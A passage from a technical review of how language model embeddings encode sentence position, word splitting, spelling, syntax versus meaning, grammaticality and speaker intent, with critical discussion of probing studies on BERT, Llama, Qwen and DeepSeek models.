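Researchers gave BERT-large pairs of consecutive sentences from books and took the vectors from its last layer. For each word, they averaged the vectors for its uses in first sentences and, separately, those for its uses in second sentences. On average, the vector for a single use was closer to its own group's average than to the other group's, with an effect size (Cohen's $d$) of −0.527, or about half a standard deviation.

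This test overstates the effect. A group's own average always minimizes the squared distance to its members, so a gap would appear even if the markers had no influence. This gap would be largest for rare words, whose averages are noisiest, and Mickus and colleagues did find smaller gaps for frequent words. Comparing each vector with averages computed from other uses would have avoided the problem.

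In their second, more informative experiment, they added up the token vectors of each sentence and compared the cosine similarities of sentence pairs with human ratings. When BERT received both sentences in one input, the rank correlation was 0.36 on one benchmark and 0.37 on another. When it received them separately, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.59. On both benchmarks, the joint input did no better than word2vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word (0.37 and 0.53). The markers may explain the lower correlations with joint input, but joint input also makes each sentence context for the other and changes the position vectors of the second sentence's words. Applications that give BERT one sentence at a time avoid the problem.

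Position within a sentence had much less influence on Laicher and colleagues' clusters. They labelled each use by whether the target word was among the first three words, the last three or in between. At the last layer, the ARI with these labels was 0.012 in English and −0.002 in German. Mickus and colleagues compared whole sentences in a two-sentence input, so the two findings are compatible. Clustering also picks up only the strongest differences, so position could shift every vector a little without changing the groups.

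### Words split into several tokens

BERT has a single token for "accordion" but splits "tomfoolery" into "tom", "fo", "ole" and "ry". Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, studied how splitting affects the similarity between word vectors. They built word pairs in which BERT splits neither word, one word or both. To get each word's vector, they averaged the vectors of its tokens and then averaged the results over ten sentences. The table gives the rank correlation between BERT's cosine similarities and a similarity score from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy.

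| Type of word | Neither split | One split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Verbs with one sense | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Nouns with several senses | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Verbs with several senses | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Words that are split into pieces usually have lower-quality vectors, except for nouns with several senses. Split words are also rarer, which could by itself make their vectors worse. But when Garí Soler and colleagues compared only words of similar frequency, the score for nouns with one sense still dropped from 0.52 with no split to 0.44 with two. More pieces did not consistently lower quality. Splits that left a word's root intact usually gave better results than splits that cut through it.

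Pairs of split words also had higher cosine similarities than other pairs, although the WordNet scores were spread in the same way across the three groups. Garí Soler and colleagues suggest that the similarities are higher partly because word pieces that continue a word have similar vectors to begin with.

The inflated values cause errors when a cutoff chosen for whole words is applied to split ones. In another test, a classifier used only cosine similarity to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its training pairs contained no split words. It was right about only 18 of the 97 pairs in which BERT split both words and the meanings differed. Similarity also varied with written form. For unsplit words, it averaged 0.62 when both sentences used the same form and 0.54 when they used different forms, such as "carry" and "carries".

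### Spelling and inflection in decoder-only models

Nobody appears to have repeated Laicher and colleagues' comparison of spelling and sense on a current decoder-only model. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reports that researchers who study meaning change mostly prompt such models and still rely on BERT-like models for vectors. The old result may not carry over, because decoder-only models' vectors, unlike BERT's, don't reflect the text after a word (*Learning to Look at the Other Side*, 2025).

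There is good evidence that a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, remains readable from its vector across layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes to predict inflection in 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In English, linear probes had an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every layer. Across models and languages, linear probes had a selectivity (accuracy margin over a control task with random labels) of 0.4 to 0.6. That control does not show whether a probe recognizes the past tense or just the ending "-ed".

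The other task was to identify the dictionary word, for example "walk" from "walked". Accuracy started at 0.8 to 1.0 in English and fell in deeper layers, though less in large decoder-only models than in BERT-like ones. Selectivity was close to zero throughout, so the probes may have memorized the dictionary word for each written form.

*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) trained linear regressions to predict the number of letters in a word from its vector in six decoder-only models. The predictions were best in the early layers, got worse in the middle and improved again near the end, but the models differed a lot. Accuracy stayed fairly high throughout in Gemma 2 and Aya, fell in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 and Falcon, and fell fastest in the two Llama models.

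Spelling may also become easier to read late in the network. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that probes for a token's characters improved sharply in later layers. This could be because the last layers prepare the next token, and a model that is about to spell a word needs its letters. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy of probes for character counts depended on the kind of text.

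### How a model rebuilds a split word

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) isolated the effect of splitting in Llama 2-7B by changing only how a word is divided into tokens. They took words that have a token of their own, forced the model to read them in two pieces, and compared the last piece's vector with the intact word's vector near the end of the network.

Some split words had vectors much closer to those of the intact words than others did. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for "fo" + "lder" but 0.51 for "fo" + "od". A similarity of 0.51 is low for this model, since a badly rebuilt word had an average similarity of about 0.43 with a *different* word that shared one of its tokens. The difference also affected the model's output. For the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the top prediction for the next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the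 time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

A linguistically sensible split can still disrupt a model's predictions. When "advanced" was split into "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. With the split "ad" + "vanced", it predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the intact word.

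To find where the model rebuilds a split word, Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the computation from a word it rebuilds successfully into one it doesn't. For example, "po" + "or" succeeds and "err" + "or" fails, though both end in the same token. Copying the output of the second layer's attention heads closed 53% of the gap between the two splits in similarity to "poor". For pairs that share their first token, like "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect (1%), while copying the output of the layer's small neural network had a 53% effect. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the small network combines it with the second.

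The same two steps occurred in all twelve models studied. Models with rotary position encoding, the usual kind today, completed most of both steps within one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each position took five to ten. The method requires an intact version of the word for comparison, so it can't assess rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits. No one seems to have tested whether those words have inflated similarities in current decoder-only models, as they do in BERT.

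Models can also rebuild words from more unusual input. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models their text one character at a time and could identify 51% to 97% of the usual word tokens from the hidden states. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama models long words with scrambled inner letters, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship". The final vector was nearly the same as for the correct spelling when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but the cosine similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Hiding the rest of the sentence hardly changed these results, so the models relied more on the letters than on the context. In the largest model, the vectors of heavily scrambled words moved away from those of the original words again in later layers.

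*TokDrift* (2025) found a similar pattern in program code when it changed only the spacing or the naming style. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the change was near 0 at the input, rose over the following layers, and then levelled off. Vectors from the first layers therefore exaggerate the difference that such changes make.

### Position in newer models

BERT adds a position vector to each token, but rotary encoding leaves the token's vector alone. It rotates the queries and keys inside attention by an angle that grows with position. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$,

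$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\,k,$$

where $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$. The comparison depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text.

Absolute position is harder to read from the vectors when a model uses rotary encoding. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compared versions of a small BERT-like model that differ in their position encoding. With absolute positions, a probe predicted a token's place in the text with an $R^2$ of 0.99 in the first two layers, though the score dropped sharply in the last layer. With rotary encoding, the $R^2$ never exceeded 0.32.

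A decoder-only model can still compute position when a task requires it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it counts the characters in a line. Averaging the hidden states at a given position over many texts can help reveal such information, because differences in content largely cancel out. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) used this method to split hidden states into a part that all texts share at that position and a part specific to each text.

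In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the content constant instead. They filled the input of Llama-4 Scout with 64 copies of the same block of 2,048 tokens and compared the vectors of the same token near the end of each copy. The vectors differed between copies, and the differences grew from layer to layer. The ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and order varied.

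Huber and colleagues attribute all of this to position, but the experiment used a single text and leaves room for doubt. Rotary encoding depends on the distances between tokens, which are the same within every copy. If the copies can't attend to one another, rotary encoding alone should therefore give identical vectors, apart from rounding errors. If they can, later copies have more text before them, so their context differs as well as their position.

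## Are syntax and meaning stored separately?

A word's spelling can change without affecting its meaning, but a change in grammar often changes the meaning too. If a model stored grammar and meaning separately, researchers could measure or remove one and leave the other alone. The experiments support only a partial separation. Some directions in the embeddings carry much more information about grammar than about meaning, and others carry much more about meaning. But the same layers and neurons are involved in both, and a word's grammatical role can be part of its meaning.

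### Trees and layers

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the vectors of ELMo and BERT contain whole *parse trees*. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "was" is one link away from "chef" and four links away from "store", even though "store" is right next to it. The structural probe is a matrix $B$, trained on sentences that people have parsed, so that for any two words

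$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the words' vectors and $d$ is the number of links between them. Hewitt's blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, explains how to turn the distances into a tree, which is to connect all the words in the way that makes the total distance smallest. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for baselines such as ELMo's starting vectors, which contain no context.

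The matrix can discard most of the information in a vector, so its success doesn't show that grammar is stored separately from everything else. The trees also depend partly on word order. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately and found large differences. The usual distance between the related words and the variety of words at the head of the relation predicted most of these differences.

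Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for grammar and meaning in different layers of the 24-layer version of BERT. They trained probes for eight tasks and estimated which layers each task relied on. Parts of speech appeared in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them.

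This order holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labeled "Toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organization, the sports team, after probes on later layers identified Toronto as the one being "smoked". The semantic role was therefore identified before the correct entity type, which is supposedly simpler to determine.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reported a similar progression in the 12-layer version of BERT, with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Probes were best at predicting sentence length at layer 3, the main phrases of a sentence at layer 7, and whether two joined clauses were in the wrong order at layer 9. But the groups overlap, since detecting disturbed word order, a syntactic task, also peaked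 at layer 9, and identifying whether the subject was singular or plural, which they counted as semantic, peaked at layer 6. Word endings also make some of the semantic tasks easy. A probe could identify the tense of a sentence with 82% accuracy at the first layer.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. However, a peak only shows the layer where a probe can most easily read a property. Grammar and meaning could peak in different layers and still share directions in every layer, so separating them requires changing one and measuring the other.

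### One average for grammar and one for meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried this on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. They had other language models write roughly 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, such as "We must carefully observe the rules".

To isolate its grammar, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech: pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items" both fit this template. Since these sentences mean different things, averaging should cancel most of the meaning and leave what they share. The result is the *syntactic average*, $S$. They used 96 templates, each with at least five sentences. *Disentangling syntax and semantics in the brain with deep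 networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021) had earlier used averages of this kind on GPT-2 to study brain activity.

To isolate the meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish to get the *semantic average*, $T$. The translations have roughly the same meaning but differ in wording and much of their grammar. Neither average includes the original sentence.

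They then removed one kind of information from the sentence's vector $X$ by subtracting its projection onto the matching average:

$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\,S.$$

For example, if $X = (4, 3)$ and $S = (2, 0)$, then $X \cdot S = 8$ and $\lVert S \rVert^2 = 4$. The formula subtracts $2S = (4, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 3)$, which is perpendicular to $S$. Replacing $S$ with $T$ in the formula removes the meaning instead. Each template has its own $S$ and each sentence has its own $T$, so the experiment does not test for a single "syntax direction" that works for all texts.

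### Comparing neighbours

To measure the effect, Acevedo and colleagues compared each original sentence with a partner. In the grammar test, the partner had the same template but an unrelated meaning. In the meaning test, it was an English paraphrase with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care".

Their measure checks whether sentences that are close together have partners that are close together. It takes each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and looks up how near the corresponding sentences are in the other set, where rank 1 means the nearest. With $N$ sentences in each set,

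$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right),$$

where $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in set $A$. If the two sets have nothing in common, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the similarity is 0. If all nearest neighbours match, it is close to 1. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, so even a high value allows for a lot of mismatch.

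The results depended on how the sentence vectors were built. Joining the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, which preserves word order, gave sentences with the same grammar a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the vectors lowered this similarity, though it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging gave a higher similarity than joining, probably because a paraphrase expresses the same meaning in a different order.

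The layer profiles differed too. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and highest in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, had a comparable profile. In Gemma3-12B, similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped.

Removing the matching average considerably lowered both grammatical similarity and the similarity between paraphrases. Removing semantic averages left grammatical similarity almost unchanged, and had about the same effect as removing the semantic averages of unrelated sentences. Removing syntactic averages, however, also lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing the average of a random template did. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that it is easier to isolate syntax from semantics than the reverse.

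### Two measures that disagree

Acevedo and colleagues also tested the vectors with two probes. One is a linear classifier that identifies a sentence's template. The other ranks all the paraphrases by their vectors' cosine similarity to a sentence's vector and counts how often the correct paraphrase is in the top three. The table gives the best result across DeepSeek-V3's layers.

| Removed from the sentence's vector | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
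|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random semantic average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| A random syntactic average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The evidence for a clean separation is mixed. Removing meaning hurt only the paraphrase test and removing grammar hurt only the template test, which suggests that the two are separate. But removing grammar also made the right paraphrase easier to find, while making paraphrases less similar on the neighbour measure.

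A likely reason is that the two measures compare different things. Recall compares a sentence directly with its paraphrase. The paraphrases are designed to have different structures, so grammatical information makes the pair harder to match, and removing it should improve recall.

The neighbour measure never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase, and shared grammar can raise its score. Suppose the nearest neighbour of "We must carefully observe the rules" is "They should quickly repair the roads" because the two have the same grammar. If the model that wrote the paraphrases turned both into passives, the paraphrases will also be near each other for the same reason. Removing the syntactic average from the originals would then break the match between the two sets of neighbours, even if no meaning were lost. One could test this explanation by checking whether sentences with the same template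 tend to have paraphrases with the same structure.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest instead that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. This loss could explain the lower similarity, but on its own it would also lower recall. Alternatively, the syntactic averages may still contain some meaning. Some templates have only a few sentences, which may share a topic. Removing that topic could move broad groups of related sentences apart without making individual paraphrases harder to identify.

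The rise in recall is also small and comes from a single run. The table reports the best layer for each condition separately, so the 0.85 and the 0.90 may come from different layers, while the drop in similarity is measured at the same layer before and after removal. Recall rose in the two smaller models too, from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma3-12B.

The fall in template accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10 is less informative than it looks, because the method uses the correct answer to decide what to remove. The classifier was trained on intact vectors, and it probably recognizes a template largely by the size of a vector's component along that template's average. Removing this component removes the evidence for the correct template but not for the other 95. In both smaller models, accuracy fell to 0.01, about what random guessing would give. A classifier trained on the altered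 vectors might still find the template, so Jiang recommends training a new probe after an ablation.

### How much of a vector do the averages explain?

Acevedo and colleagues also measured what share of a sentence vector's squared length lies along each average. For the syntactic average, this is

$$\frac{(X \cdot S)^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2\,\lVert S \rVert^2},$$

the squared cosine of the angle between $X$ and $S$. Before calculating it, they subtracted the mean of all the original sentences, and they adjusted $S$ to be perpendicular to $T$ so as not to count any overlap twice.

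The syntactic share was larger in the early layers and the semantic share in the central ones. Together they reached at most about 40%, in the central layers. The remaining 60% or more could include grammar and meaning that a simple average misses, and other information, such as predictions of upcoming text. The share doesn't measure importance, since a feature can explain little of the variance and still matter to the output, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks.

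In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, syntactic averages accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early on. The semantic share grew gradually later. A model can therefore learn the regularities behind the templates well before it represents what translations have in common.

The averages were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.1. This is weak evidence for separate directions, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

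### Is it really syntax?

The syntactic average represents a sequence of parts of speech, and sentences with the same sequence can differ in grammatical structure. In an example from Acevedo and colleagues, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" describes the eating, while "in the plot" describes the twist. However, when they checked samples from all their templates, they found that each template tended to have a single structure.

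A more serious problem is that sentences with the same template also look alike. They have the same number of words, their determiners are mostly "the" or "a", and their modal verbs come from a short list that includes "must", "can" and "should", always in the same position. Word overlap between a sentence and its partner averaged only about 10%, but the positions of a few common words may be enough to identify many templates. This would also explain why grammatical similarity was already high in the first layers, before the model had done much processing. A text baseline would show how much of the 0.85 accuracy comes from such cues.

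Templates also contain some meaning. The tags distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs, and sentences with a modal verb are often about what someone can or should do. The semantic averages may also contain some grammar. The Spanish translation "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" has its object after the verb, as the English sentence does, although not all the other languages follow this order.

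The random controls raise a related doubt. In the middle layers, when token vectors were joined, removing the wrong template's average lowered grammatical similarity about as much as removing the right one's. Acevedo and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that templates overlap. Many contain a determiner followed by a noun, so removing the wrong average could still remove some of the right template's grammar.

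The short sentences also limit what the experiment can show about complex grammar. Hewitt and Manning's sentence about the chef has 11 words and would have been too long. Syntax differs most from word order in sentences like that one, where a word's grammatical partner is far away.

### Shared neurons

Two kinds of information can use the same neurons and still be separable. Suppose one neuron's value is $s + m$ and another's is $s - m$, where $s$ stands for syntax and $m$ for meaning. Each neuron responds to both syntax and meaning, so switching off either neuron damages both kinds of information. But adding the two values gives $2s$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $2m$.

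In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in language models. They trained a linear map that divides a sentence's vector into a block for syntax, a block for meaning and a remainder. The training grouped sentences with the same template but different words in the syntax block, and paraphrases in the meaning block. The strictest version of the map could only sort neurons into blocks, while looser versions could rotate or stretch the space. The learned blocks separated syntax from meaning, although overlapping sets of neurons carried both.

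The training forces the blocks to be separate, so the evidence is that each block works much better for its own kind of similarity than for the other. This finding agrees with Acevedo and colleagues' main result and, like theirs, relies on templates. "Stored separately" is still a misleading description, because nothing in the model marks the boundary between the blocks. A researcher has to learn the division from examples, and different examples could give a different division.

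### A direction for grammaticality

A simpler property than a sentence's template is whether the sentence is grammatical, as "These dogs like to jump" is and "These dogs likes to jump" is not. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for this property in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the vector of the final punctuation mark at the last layer and subtracted the average vector for that mark, so that the mark itself could not serve as a cue. They then calculated the difference-in-means direction, which is the average for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones.

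They learned the direction from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentence pairs, each covering a specific kind of error. They counted a test as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13% of the sets in the smallest model to 94% in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on the successful English tests averaged only about 67% in five of the strongest models. The direction therefore contains information about grammaticality, but it often misclassifies individual sentences.

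The signal also appeared only once the two versions of a sentence diverged. In the example above, they are the same up to "dogs". Directions learned just before the versions diverged did no better than chance, while those learned at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, or after it, worked in all 25 models.

A direction learned from one kind of error usually worked on other kinds too, but this could be because the test sets resembled one another. Li and Kim therefore measured how similar each pair of sets was in sentence length, vocabulary and the model's vectors. Directions transferred better between more similar sets, but accuracy stayed well above the shuffled baseline after a regression accounted for these similarities. Because this check compares one set with another, it does not test whether length or vocabulary separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences *within* a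 set, though the use of closely matched sentence pairs limits that risk.

Probability is another possible confound, since ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable. Li and Kim reversed this link by learning the direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 percentage points.

They also tested whether bad grammar was being confused with odd meaning. When all the test sentences were implausible, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average. Directions for grammaticality transferred to properties such as plausibility and truth in only 11% of cases, compared with 56% between kinds of grammatical error. Subtracting the part shared with those properties from a grammaticality direction barely changed its performance, but subtracting the average of the other grammaticality directions left it close to useless.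 Different errors therefore have something in common that implausible sentences mostly lack.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They made ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a logistic regression to tell them from the originals. For example, "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" became "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". Insertions and deletions also change a sentence's length and often its meaning, so a high score on this data would prove little.

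The tests on other data are more convincing. On three benchmarks of grammatical judgments, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the model's own probabilities did. It did worse than those probabilities at separating plausible from implausible grammatical sentences, a test on which a probe that had mainly learned to detect nonsense should have done well. The probe also transferred from English to other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for the model's probabilities. English word lists can't explain this transfer, though the languages may share cues such as punctuation.

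These two studies give better evidence than the templates do that a grammatical property can have a largely separate direction. But the property is narrow, since a direction that detects an error doesn't show which word is the subject. Li and Kim also note that nobody has yet connected this direction to the model's representation of sentence structure.

### When grammar changes the meaning

Even a perfect method for separating syntax from meaning would face cases where one really does affect the other. In "The dog chased the cat", grammar determines which animal is running away. Grammar can also affect how a reader understands a single noun, because subjects usually do things and objects usually have things done to them.

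Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, tested whether BERT's vectors reflect how grammatical constructions affect a word's meaning. They used 535 words that people had rated on 65 features, such as having human-like intentions or moving like a living thing. For each word, they averaged BERT's vectors over groups of similar uses and trained a small neural network to predict the ratings from these averages. They could then apply the network to individual uses of a word to see how the predicted features changed with context.

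They used 486 natural sentences and a version of each with the subject and object swapped. For example, "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". Natural subjects scored higher than natural objects on features related to people and movement, as expected, because people and animals are often subjects. But on average, the same noun also scored higher on these features as a subject than as an object, whichever position it held originally.

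A classifier using only the predicted features classified nouns as subjects or objects with 80% accuracy in natural sentences. It still reached 73% in swapped sentences, where the nouns' usual meanings point to the wrong answer. The vectors therefore reflected both the noun's ordinary meaning and its role in the sentence.

Smaller changes in grammar had effects too. Chronis and colleagues compared phrases such as "a beautiful three days" with "three beautiful days". Linguists have argued that the first phrase presents the days as a single unit, and its noun scored higher on "measure" and "unit". The same happened with nouns that are not normally measures. "Meals" scored 0.18 on "measure" in "They consumed an ugly five meals" and 0.05 in "They consumed five ugly meals".

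Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *semantic-features*, used the same approach to study "London" in "I sent London the letter" and "I sent the letter to London". The first sentence suggests that London is a person, because the recipient in this construction is usually a person, while the second allows it to be a place. At BERT's eighth layer, the predicted score for human-like intentions, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 0.89 in the first sentence and 0.48 in the second. The score for having a fixed location was 1.83 and 3.43, respectively. Across 450 such sentence pairs and three BERT-like models, the person-related features changed in the expected direction in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and layer.

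If these effects are real changes in meaning, removing all grammatical information from a vector would also remove some of what the word means in that sentence. A researcher looking for a direction that represents "person" would then be wrong to treat all the grammatical information in it as contamination.

However, the network that predicts the features could also explain these results. Words for people appear as subjects more often than words for things do, so their average vectors probably contain more information about being a subject. The network could have learned to treat this information as a cue for human-like intentions. It would then score any subject higher on them, whether or not BERT represents that noun as more human. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge more generally that they can't be certain which effects come from BERT and which from their trained network. Training the network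 on words that appear equally often as subjects and grammatical objects would show how much of the effect remains without this cue.

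## Do the vectors record what a speaker is trying to do?

Unlike its grammar, a sentence's purpose often depends on who is speaking and why. A model's vectors can reflect that purpose only as far as the text reveals it. The text usually does this through particular words, so a probe that seems to detect the purpose may have detected only those words. The best evidence that vectors encode more than the words comes from messages with identical endings and different openings. A probe could tell what the sender wanted even when the openings were worded in ways it had never seen, but the messages cover only a few situations.

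### Implicature, presupposition and speech acts

An *implicature* is something that a speaker suggests without stating. "Some students passed the exam" suggests that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be literally true if everyone had passed. The speaker can take the suggestion back by adding that all of them passed.

A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. "Rose's drawing stunned the audience" presupposes that Rose has a drawing, and so does "Rose's drawing did not stun the audience". Presuppositions survive negation in this way, which distinguishes them from ordinary consequences of a sentence. *PROPRES* (2023) tests language models on this property.

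A *speech act* is what someone does by saying something. "Could you close the window?" is usually a request, and *DRInQ* (2026) lists other uses of questions, including insults, warnings and invitations.

All three are hard to probe because they usually come with telltale words. "Some" signals the implicature, "Rose's" signals the presupposition, and "could you" often begins a request. Relations between sentences are hard to probe for the same reason. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) points out that connectives such as "because" often mark the relation unambiguously. A probe for explanations could therefore score well by detecting "because".

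### Early tests of presupposition and "some"

Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. They then removed the words that trigger a presupposition. For example, "Alice's painting is amazing" became "Alice is amazing", which no longer implies that Alice has a painting. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 35.2%, and BERT's from 70.6% to 62.4%.

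The change did affect BERT's predictions, however. It classified the second sentence as following from the first in 707 of the 1,900 original pairs and in only 7 of the altered ones. Almost all of its remaining errors were false contradictions.

Other results are clearer evidence of shortcuts. In pairs such as "It is Helen that talked about Cheryl" and "No one talked about Cheryl", BERT correctly labeled every contradiction that contained "no one", but it was right on only 53% of the pairs without that phrase. When Kabbara and Cheung changed the names in the first sentence, so that the two sentences were about different people, BERT's accuracy on the possession examples fell to 26.3%.

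Evidence from this period was mixed. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, found that BERT recognized what "only" presupposes even under negation. In *NOPE* (2021), misleading examples hurt transformers much less than simpler models, which suggests that the transformers did not rely mainly on shared words. But Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President!*, describe a 2024 benchmark on which larger models, including Llama-2-70B, still relied on shallow cues for presuppositions. All these studies tested the models' answers, so they provide only indirect evidence of what the vectors contain.

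Two studies of "some" used the vectors themselves. *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences* (Schuster, Chen and Degen, 2019) used people's ratings of how strongly "some" suggested "not all" in 1,362 utterances from telephone conversations. A small network was trained to predict these ratings from BERT's vectors, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.78 on new utterances. The network had learned several cues that people also respond to, such as that "some of the cookies" suggests "not all" more strongly than "some cookies" does. The raters had also seen the ten preceding utterances, but giving these to the network did not improve its predictions. It could therefore do well from the wording of the sentence alone, without any information about the speaker's situation.

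Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, compared sentence vectors without training a probe. In 198 sentences such as "Some information should be secret", they replaced "some" with either "not all" or "possibly all". The original sentence's vector was closer to that of the "not all" version in 170 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2. Cho and Kim conclude that in both models "some" is closer to its implicature, "not all", than to its literal meaning, "possibly all". However, the word "possibly" could move a vector away from the original for reasons unrelated to implicature. Making the same replacements in sentences that begin with "many" or "the" would show how much of the difference comes from the words alone.

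Newer models interpret implicatures better. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models' interpretations are closer to people's, and Kang (2026) found answers comparable to humans'. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model's vectors represent the speaker's purpose, or whether a probe could detect that purpose without relying on telltale words.

### The same ending after different openings

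Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tried to separate a sender's purpose from the wording. In 120 short messages, someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of a message differ only in the opening, and both end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." One sender begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", and another begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

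Kwon trained a logistic regression probe on the model's vector at the last position before its reply to predict what the sender wanted. The messages end identically, so the probe can't use their final words. It could still use the opening of each message, because attention can carry information from there to the last position.

To deal with the opening, Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each wish and used *leave-one-phrasing-out* testing, which trains the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tests it on the eighth, rotating through all eight pairs. A text baseline that counts words scored 0.48 on the unseen phrasings, which is about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24.

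In a control without held-out phrasings, where the wording alone revealed the answer, the probe scored 1.00 even at layer 6. Kwon therefore takes the rise in scores across layers in the main test as a sign that the model computes the intent. All six models in the study reached 1.00 at their best layers. Two models not yet trained as assistants reached 0.99, so they had learned the distinction from predicting text.

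Word similarity could be a simpler explanation for part of this result. A word counter trained on examples with "flaws" can't apply what it learned to "weaknesses", but a language model gives the two words similar vectors. The probe might therefore detect that the opening mentions criticism even if the vectors don't represent what the sender wants. A text baseline built from the model's starting vectors would help test this, since those vectors contain word similarities but no context.

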